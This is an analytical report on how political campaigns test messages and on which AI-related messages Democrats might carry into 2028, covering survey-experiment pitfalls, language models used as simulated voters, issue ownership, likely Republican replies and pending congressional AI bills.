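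Blue Rose Research's March survey, which questioned 6,594 people through online panels, came closer to measuring votes. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the survey ended by testing how well an ad script increased support for Democrats. The script claimed that AI was projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that objects to populist attacks on the industry, says mainstream research on AI and employment projects nothing close to that figure, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

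ITIF has identified a real weakness of message testing, because a randomized test can show that a claim persuades people whether or not it is true. The result for a false claim may not apply to an accurate version of the ad. If voters respond to a warning that three-quarters of all jobs will be lost, a campaign cannot assume that they will respond the same way to a warning about one job in 20. An opponent who disproves the number can also use the error to discredit the rest of the ad.

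Language models have made it much cheaper to produce messages for these tests. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments with messages written by a model. The messages moved attitudes and support for candidates, but tailoring them to the reader did not detectably improve them. A campaign can now draft a thousand messages in an afternoon, but it still has to test them on thousands of people to find out which one works best.

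### How a winning message can fail

A campaign that tests many messages and picks the one with the best result will usually overestimate that message's effect. Suppose it tests 20 messages whose true effects average 1.2 points and typically differ from that average by 0.5 points, like the ads in the 2020 races below the presidency. Suppose also that random error typically adds or subtracts 2 points. The winner will appear to have an effect of about 5 points, but its true effect will average only about 1.4, barely better than a message chosen at random. With 16 times as many people in the test, the typical error falls to half a point, and the winner's true effect averages about 1.9.

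Coppock and colleagues noted that if they had published only their statistically significant results on favorability, readers would have seen three ads that backfired and one that did very well, and might have invented theories to explain the difference. (*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the best result from more than 0.5 to just over 0.4 on the five-point scale.) A similar problem may affect beliefs about the 2024 election. Way to Win argues that a Trump ad attacking Kamala Harris over transgender rights owes its reputation largely to one widely publicized randomized test. Way to Win has its own reasons to play down that ad, but one test is weak support for a party's strategy. The remedy is to test the winning ad again on new people and rely only on the second result.

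The effects of campaign messages also fade. In late August 2016, canvassers in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly 6 points, according to Kalla and Broockman. By election day the effect on those voters had disappeared, and the same canvassing no longer worked when repeated in the fall. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas ran television ads many months before an election, and they lost their effect within a week. The message with the largest immediate effect may not be the one whose effect lasts longest.

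Tomorrow Together could check for this by interviewing people again a month later, but many would not respond. If half responded, the group would have to start with twice as many people to detect a 2-point effect in the second interview. At $2.50 an interview, each test would cost about $147,000, and the budget would cover seven.

Most online tests show one side's message alone, while voters in a presidential race hear both sides. Kalla and Broockman suspect that competing arguments are one reason persuasion disappears near a general election. Researchers can imitate that competition by dividing people into four groups, who see the message, the reply, both or neither. Measuring how much the reply weakens the message takes about four times as many people as an ordinary test. It also requires a reply as good as the one the other side will use. Engagious tested an optimistic script that promised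 gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants found its arguments weak, but a Republican campaign would probably choose different ones.

Results from 2027 may also no longer hold in 2028. Hewitt and colleagues found that features associated with better ads in 2018 did not predict better ads in 2020. The evidence within one election is more encouraging. Coppock and colleagues showed seven ads in more than one week of the 2016 race and found no significant change in the ads' effects. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed tests of policy ads and found that the ads that did better in the first test tended to do better six months later.

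Voters' opinions on AI are likely to be less stable than their opinions on most subjects. News of one incident gave Engagious a new argument for its script between two rounds of tests only weeks apart, and Kriger has said that worse incidents are possible in the next year. A finding from early 2027 that voters dismiss catastrophe as science fiction could be out of date by summer. The group would do well to spend part of its money in 2027 on finding promising messages and keep enough to test them again in 2028. It could also interview a panel of voters now and re-interview them within days of an incident. The first interviews would give it a baseline for measuring how far opinion had moved, which a poll begun after the incident would lack.

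### Language models as simulated voters

Some message testers now replace people with a language model. They give it a profile, such as a 52-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, then a message, and ask how that person would respond. Repeating this with thousands of profiles produces survey-like results within hours and at little cost. *The other side tested their message. Here’s what that costs you* is an undated web page that promotes tested language on AI policy. It says an "audience simulation" showed that a draft gave readers nothing to do, and that one line survived three simulated retellings. The page gives no evidence that real people reacted the same way.

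A larger simulated sample does not solve this problem. The formula for sample size covers only random error, which shrinks as more people answer. If a model misjudges how Ohio nurses react to a message by 3 points, asking it 100,000 times will produce a precise estimate that is still off by 3 points. Since good messages may differ by half a point, a model that gets general opinion right could still rank them almost at random.

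AI politics is especially hard to simulate. A model learns from text written before its training ended, so it may know little about how voters reacted to last month's incident. Its developer has also trained it in how to talk about AI, and may have an interest in the regulation the message proposes. Both problems could bias the model's predictions in ways that are hard to see from its answers, though they don't necessarily make the predictions useless.

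Tomorrow Together could measure how well simulation works at almost no extra cost by recording a model's prediction before each test on people, then comparing predictions with results after 20 or 30 tests. The tests would have to be large, or random error in the answers would make even a good model seem inaccurate. If the predictions were accurate enough, the group could use a model to narrow 200 drafts to 20 and spend its money on testing those with voters. Until the predictions prove accurate, simulated voters are better suited to catching confusing sentences than to choosing what a presidential candidate should say.

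## Which AI message Democrats should carry into 2028, and how Republicans may answer

Most Democrats agree that the government should regulate AI but disagree about how to campaign on it. Some want to attack the industry's executives, some want to warn of catastrophe, and others want to talk only about electric bills. A more cautious group wants to promise rules without sounding hostile to the technology. Tomorrow Together's researchers will have to decide which of these arguments to test, and its founders have already taken a side.

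### The case against AI executives

Flaherty made the populist argument early in 2026, in the op-ed that AlterNet summarized. He warned that AI threatens urban professionals, a central part of a Democratic coalition that already seemed too small to win a national election. He also saw a chance to unite these professionals with people hurt by earlier economic changes, such as an unemployed 25-year-old software engineer in Tucson with an underemployed autoworker in Detroit. He urged Democrats to "monopolize" the issue before they lost voters they took for granted.

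An attack on executives would give the engineer and the autoworker a common opponent, even if they agree on little else. It also relies on many voters' existing belief that Democrats are tougher on big corporations. Alyssa Cass, a consultant who advised Alex Bores in his Manhattan primary, sees it as a way to talk about corruption as well. Winsor (2026) interviewed her and four other Democratic strategists for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, and all five wanted the party to be more aggressive.

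Winsor also cites a Navigator poll of battleground voters in which 65 percent agreed that AI executives are part of "a corrupt elite". The statement also included accusations that they sell addictive products and manipulate politics, so it is unclear which charge people agreed with. In the same poll, 62 percent of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the impact of large technology companies, social media and AI. Many of these voters might therefore doubt a Democrat who promised to take on the industry.

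These executives disagree about AI policy, which complicates Ganapathy's view that attacking them carries "zero risk." Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a slowdown, and his company helped fund a network that supports regulation. A candidate who attacks every AI executive will attack some whose warnings support her case. If she spares a few, she has to explain why to voters who have heard of almost none of them.

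Tomorrow Together could test the idea with two ads that promise the same regulation, only one of which attacks executives. If the attack ad won over more independents and Republicans than the other, even after they heard a Republican reply, the founders would have good evidence for their approach. If it worked only on Democrats, it could help a candidate in the 2028 primaries but would do little in the general election.

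### Shor and the fear of catastrophe

David Shor thinks politicians should talk about the AI dangers that sound like science fiction. He predicted "enormous dividends" for the first party and the first politicians to do it well, according to Raw Story. ABC News reported that he told Democrats in Denver they were watching "the birth of a new political issue".

His advice depends on timing. Voters have heard both parties talk about taxes and health care for decades, so one more speech changes few minds. Few politicians have talked about AI that improves itself or escapes human control, so one who does so early could become the person voters associate with the subject. If a serious incident happens before 2028, a candidate who had warned of it would look more farsighted than one who had discussed only electric bills.

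Several possible presidential candidates already speak this way, so any advantage from speaking first may be mostly gone. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within about a day, at least 22 governors and members of Congress, all but three of them Democrats, responded by calling for legislation, according to Beeton (2026), in *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers*. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut wrote of companies racing to build a "death machine". Representative Ro Khanna of California called for a federal agency and for criminal penalties for releasing uncertified AI models. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, said on NBC that AI "of course" poses a threat to humanity.

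Some writers on the left think this is a mistake. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, argue that panic produces bad policy and that Democrats could use existing laws instead. They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money very quickly and may want a slowdown for financial reasons. They see Amodei's proposal to let the biggest AI companies coordinate to moderate their pace as the beginnings of a cartel. If they are right, Democrats who repeat the companies' warnings may be helping those companies escape competition.

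A financial motive does not make the warnings false, however. Existing consumer protection law also mostly punishes companies after they have harmed someone, which would be too late in a catastrophe. The criticism is more persuasive as a reason to choose the remedy carefully. A candidate can warn about dangerous AI and still oppose letting the largest companies set the rules together.

A test would support Shor's advice only if it showed that a catastrophe message wins more votes than one about jobs or bills. The researchers should also check whether the effect lasts through months without an AI incident. If the message works only in the weeks after an incident, Democrats should prepare it now and save most of their advertising money for those weeks.

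### Electric bills and data centers

Democrats who want to focus on data centers can point to Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia, who criticized data centers in their successful 2025 campaigns for governor. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, explained the appeal in Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026): "Voters don't like subsidizing rich people."

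Voters can follow this argument without trusting a researcher's forecast, because they can see the data center and their own electric bill. A Reuters/Ipsos poll published on Election Day found that 42 percent of registered voters considered limits on data center construction very important or their most important issue, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. The argument also fits the advice moderate Democrats gave after the midterms. Lis Smith, a centrist strategist who helped organize the Denver conference, told Hurowitz (2026), in *The Future Is Bright for the Democrats*, that candidates who don't talk about the cost of living are "doing it wrong".

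The party's likely presidential candidates seem to prefer familiar subjects too. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, reported on a study of nearly 30,000 social media posts and 3,868 press releases connected to 21 possible contenders. Between January and mid-October, technology became the second most common topic in the press releases, after jobs and the economy. Data centers and bans on phones in schools came up most. The study therefore shows a rise in talk about technology generally, some of it unrelated to AI. Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of the industry, commissioned the study.

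A data center message could be less useful in a presidential race than it was for governors. State regulators set most household electricity rates, so a president has limited power to lower them. Democratic governors will also share the blame if bills keep rising. And Republicans can easily take the same position, as Josh Hawley did in November when he supported a national moratorium on new data centers.

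The most useful experiment would compare an ad that blames data centers for high electric bills with one that attacks high electric bills without mentioning data centers. If the two work equally well, data centers are only one example of a cost-of-living message, and Democrats can use another example wherever it fits better. If the data center ad wins more votes, including in places with no data centers nearby, AI adds something to an ordinary message about prices.

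### Rules with support for innovation

The more cautious Democrats want regulation but worry about sounding opposed to the technology. One House staffer told Axios in January that there was "equal political risk" in simply condemning data centers, because Democrats could seem as one-sided as Republicans. Riki Parikh, who works for a group that lobbies on AI security, recommended Senator Mark Warner of Virginia as a model. Warner's first reelection ad raised concerns about AI and jobs but also said innovation could give everyone a fair shot.

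There is a good argument for this approach. According to Navigator, most Americans use AI every week, and about as many like it as dislike it. They may want protection from its dangers without giving up a tool they find useful. A candidate who describes only the harms could seem out of touch to a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes. The approach would also leave a Democratic president freer to govern, since the country may want the tax revenue, medical research and jobs that the industry promises.

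The American Innovation Policy Forum is trying to turn this outlook into a program. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior officials from the Obama and Biden administrations advise its fellows, who were due to start briefing lawmakers in the fall. As an example of what happens when nobody consults the community, Roark told Axios about a huge data center proposed in Utah the same month the governor asked residents to save water. The developers later scaled back their plans. If Roark is right, some opponents of data centers would accept construction on better terms, though many may not want one at all. Listening sessions are a reasonable way to find out what those terms are.

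Other Democrats have been cautious because they fear hostile campaign spending. *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that party strategists advised midterm candidates not to antagonize groups that support the AI industry. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, described a "chilling effect". He said candidates saw little benefit in taking a position that might bring $20 million of hostile spending into their race, so saying nothing was often easier.

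The case for a friendlier AI message as a way to avoid attack ads has weakened since the midterms. Leading the Future spent heavily against one Democrat in a primary and then largely stayed out of contested races. The advice could become sound again in 2028, when several Democrats will compete for the same donors and a super PAC could help one by attacking another. But fear of attack ads is not evidence that voters prefer a friendlier message. Campaigns should keep the two reasons separate so they don't present a decision about donors as one about voters.

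Critics on the left suspect this had already happened at the Denver conference. Stancil (2026), in *What's Next?*, argues that moderates there accepted the need to make life affordable but stayed vague to avoid offending their billionaire donors. Majority Democrats, the political organization behind the event, gets money from Wall Street and Silicon Valley, including from some donors with ties to AI. Hurowitz found little ideological debate at the conference and many potential candidates trying out speeches.

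The donors give Stancil reason to be suspicious, but they don't prove the moderates wrong about voters. The conference was also less hostile to populism on AI than its funding might suggest, since Shor made his case for the issue there and Flaherty and Ganapathy used the occasion to promote theirs. There would be good evidence for the cautious approach if an ad praising useful AI and promising rules won as many votes as one attacking the industry, and did better among people who use AI at work.

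### Whether Democrats can own the issue

Even the best message may not give Democrats a lasting advantage on AI. Political scientists call such an advantage "issue ownership", which means that voters see a party as better at handling a subject, whatever its latest proposal. Americans have long trusted Democrats more on health care and Social Security, and Republicans more on crime and national defense.

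John Petrocik (1996) developed the theory in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections*. He argued that campaigns rarely change which party voters trust on an issue, and instead try to make the election about problems their own party is known for handling well. He found that presidential candidates tended to emphasize those issues, and that the problems that concerned voters in 1980 helped explain how they voted.

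Petrocik wrote that a party can earn such a reputation over decades by serving the groups that care most about a problem, as Democrats did with unions and retirees, or gain one when the party in power handles something badly. He called the second kind a "lease" because it lasts only while voters blame the other side. The Democratic lead on AI looks much more like a lease. Flaherty himself attributes it to Trump's opposition to regulation, and Trump will not be on the ballot in 2028.

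AI is also too new for either party to have a long record on it, so voters may judge it by its resemblance to older issues. Democrats start with an advantage if voters see AI as an issue of corporate accountability or worker protection, while Republicans do if voters see it as a race with China. Much of the dispute over messages is therefore about what kind of issue AI will become. Shor's advice is the hardest to categorize, because voters could see a rogue AI system as either a dangerous product or a national security threat.

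In *Issue salience, issue ownership, and issue-based vote choice* (2008), Bélanger and Meguid found in Canadian election surveys that a party's reputation on an issue affected the choices only of voters who considered the issue important. A Democratic lead on AI would therefore win few votes from people who choose a candidate based on grocery prices. In *Partisan Priorities* (2013), Patrick Egan found that parties own issues because they consistently prioritize them with laws and public money, not because they perform better on them or have more popular policies. This suggests that Democrats would gain more from several years of work on AI than from finding the perfect message about it.

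Egan also found that parties respond less to public opinion on the issues they own. If the same happened with AI, Democrats might please their most committed supporters with a policy that most voters consider extreme, and trust their reputation to protect them.

A party can also lose its advantage on an issue to an opponent. In *He's Stealing My Issues!* (2004), David Holian described how Bill Clinton reduced the Republican advantage on crime in the 1990s. Clinton supported tougher punishment along with more police and prevention, which made it hard for Republicans to call him soft. A Republican who supported strict AI rules in 2028 could similarly reduce any Democratic advantage on AI.

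### How Republicans may answer

Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida is the most obvious candidate for that role. He is a likely presidential contender and one of the strongest Republican defenders of state AI laws, and he attacked the White House over the possibility that it would block them, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*. But in September he also criticized Democratic plans for AI oversight, according to Jacob B. (2026) in *DeSantis Comments on Suggestion of Democrat AI Oversight*.

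Other Florida Republicans have moved the same way. On June 1, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The same day, Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor, broke with Trump over who should regulate AI, as Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026) reported. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott turned against data centers after encouraging their construction. Republicans still lost the Texas governorship, but the year was so bad for the party that the loss is weak evidence that changing sides does not help.

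If a Republican like DeSantis or Hawley wins the nomination, Tomorrow Together's main attack from 2026 will be nearly useless. Democrats could not accuse him of siding with the industry, and House Republicans' votes on the 2025 moratorium would be three years old. Democrats would need to argue that their own rules are better, which is harder to explain in 30 seconds.

Vice President JD Vance would answer differently. He opposes heavy regulation partly on populist grounds, arguing that it protects the largest companies from smaller competitors. When AI executives called for government oversight in September, Vance said the idea felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker describes him as enthusiastic about AI but distrustful of Silicon Valley.

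This could be a strong reply to an attack on AI executives, because Vance can tell voters that the same executives are asking for the rules Democrats want to pass. Wimbish and Dayen express a similar suspicion from the left, so some Democrats already find it plausible. Democrats could respond by showing how their rules would exempt small companies and asking why Vance trusts the big ones to develop AI without rules. Researchers should include his argument whenever they test the populist message against a reply.

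Trump's position shifted during the fall, though less than it first appears. In late summer he said that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also attacked the idea of AI guardrails that day, and some congressional Republicans followed him, according to Boudreaux's *Trump bashes AI regulations as rift in Congress widens* (2026).

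Trump had stopped dismissing the danger of AI but still rejected most regulation. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" to manage carefully, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

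That may be enough for Republican voters, many of whom want some rules and also want to support the president. A Republican nominee could say that the party favors sensible guardrails while Democrats would hand the lead in AI to China. Both parties would then hold the popular position in polls that ask only whether people want AI regulated.

The China argument has weaknesses. Trahan (2026) points out in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that California has had a law on advanced AI since January and is still home to many of the leading companies. That is less than a year, and the law is fairly light, but California's experience counts against the claim that any regulation drives the industry away. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people had smuggled the company's AI chips to China, according to a dispatch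 in Broadband Breakfast. Democrats can ask why an administration so worried about China did not do more to stop the smuggling.

Republicans might also compete with Democrats on who profits from AI. In June, Bernie Sanders proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company. Trump soon said he would meet with AI companies to discuss possible government stakes in them, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). If Trump or his successor offered Americans a share of the industry's profits, a line about executives "emptying" voters' pockets would be somewhat less persuasive.

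### What the new Congress passes

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so voters can begin to judge them on their record. Trahan argues that the party should not wait for its presidential candidates, because the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds in the next two years. She is revising the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require developers to report near misses. The bill would also let the government order a company to fix or pause a dangerous model.

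Democrats have been slow to agree. In June, a commission of House Democrats led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected the draft Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, saying it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, opposed the draft's preemption of state laws. Lieu promised that the commission would give party leaders its own framework by the end of the year. Greg Landsman of Ohio plans to combine proposals on electricity costs, water use and secrecy in a single data center bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

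Trump can veto any of these bills, and Democrats will need some Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. If Democrats compromise on a law that Trump signs, the country gets some protection, but Republicans can share the credit and the parties differ less clearly on AI. If Democrats pass a stronger bill through the House and Trump or Senate Republicans block it, they keep that contrast but the country gets no new law.

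The second course could look better to a campaign strategist, but it would be worse for the public if a serious incident happened in the meantime. It may not even be better politics. Egan's findings suggest that parties build a reputation on an issue by making it a priority in government, and Democrats would be doing that if they wrote a compromise and pushed it through. A bill designed to fail might persuade people that Democrats would rather argue than find a solution, which is roughly what the many voters who trust neither party may already suspect.

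Republicans can also cite Democratic governors' mixed record on AI regulation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two AI safety bills the day after Coxon resigned, but Colorado's Democratic governor had replaced his state's broad AI law with a weaker one in May. A Democratic nominee who promises strict rules will have to explain why a governor from the same party weakened his state's.

### Slogans and policies

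Message research could make this problem worse. A party that knows which words win votes can use them without deciding what to do about AI, and a line about greedy executives commits a candidate to almost nothing. Stancil's complaint about the Denver conference was that moderates had done this with affordability, a much older issue, by adopting the language without the specifics.

Such research can also show which policies voters will support, as its defenders can argue, but only if the researchers test policies. One way to do this is a conjoint experiment, in which each person chooses between two invented candidates whose positions a computer picks at random. One candidate might favor outside safety audits and state AI laws, while the other favors a single national standard and money for displaced workers. After thousands of choices, the researchers can estimate how much each position adds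 to a candidate's chance of being chosen.

Conjoint experiments can distinguish between policies that look equally popular in ordinary polls. Most people support nearly every safety rule when they consider it alone, as participants in Engagious's dial tests did with all six policies they saw. In a conjoint experiment, people have to choose between candidates, and the policies can come with drawbacks, such as slower medical research or fewer construction jobs. The results still somewhat overstate how much a policy would help a candidate, because participants learn exactly where each candidate stands and many real voters never do.

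No survey can show whether a policy will work. Voters may like safety audits, but they cannot say whether the auditors would recognize a dangerous model. People who understand the technology have to settle that question before a campaign decides how best to describe the audits. Tomorrow Together could help by testing the main provisions of Trahan's bill and Lieu's framework early in 2027, while lawmakers can still change them.
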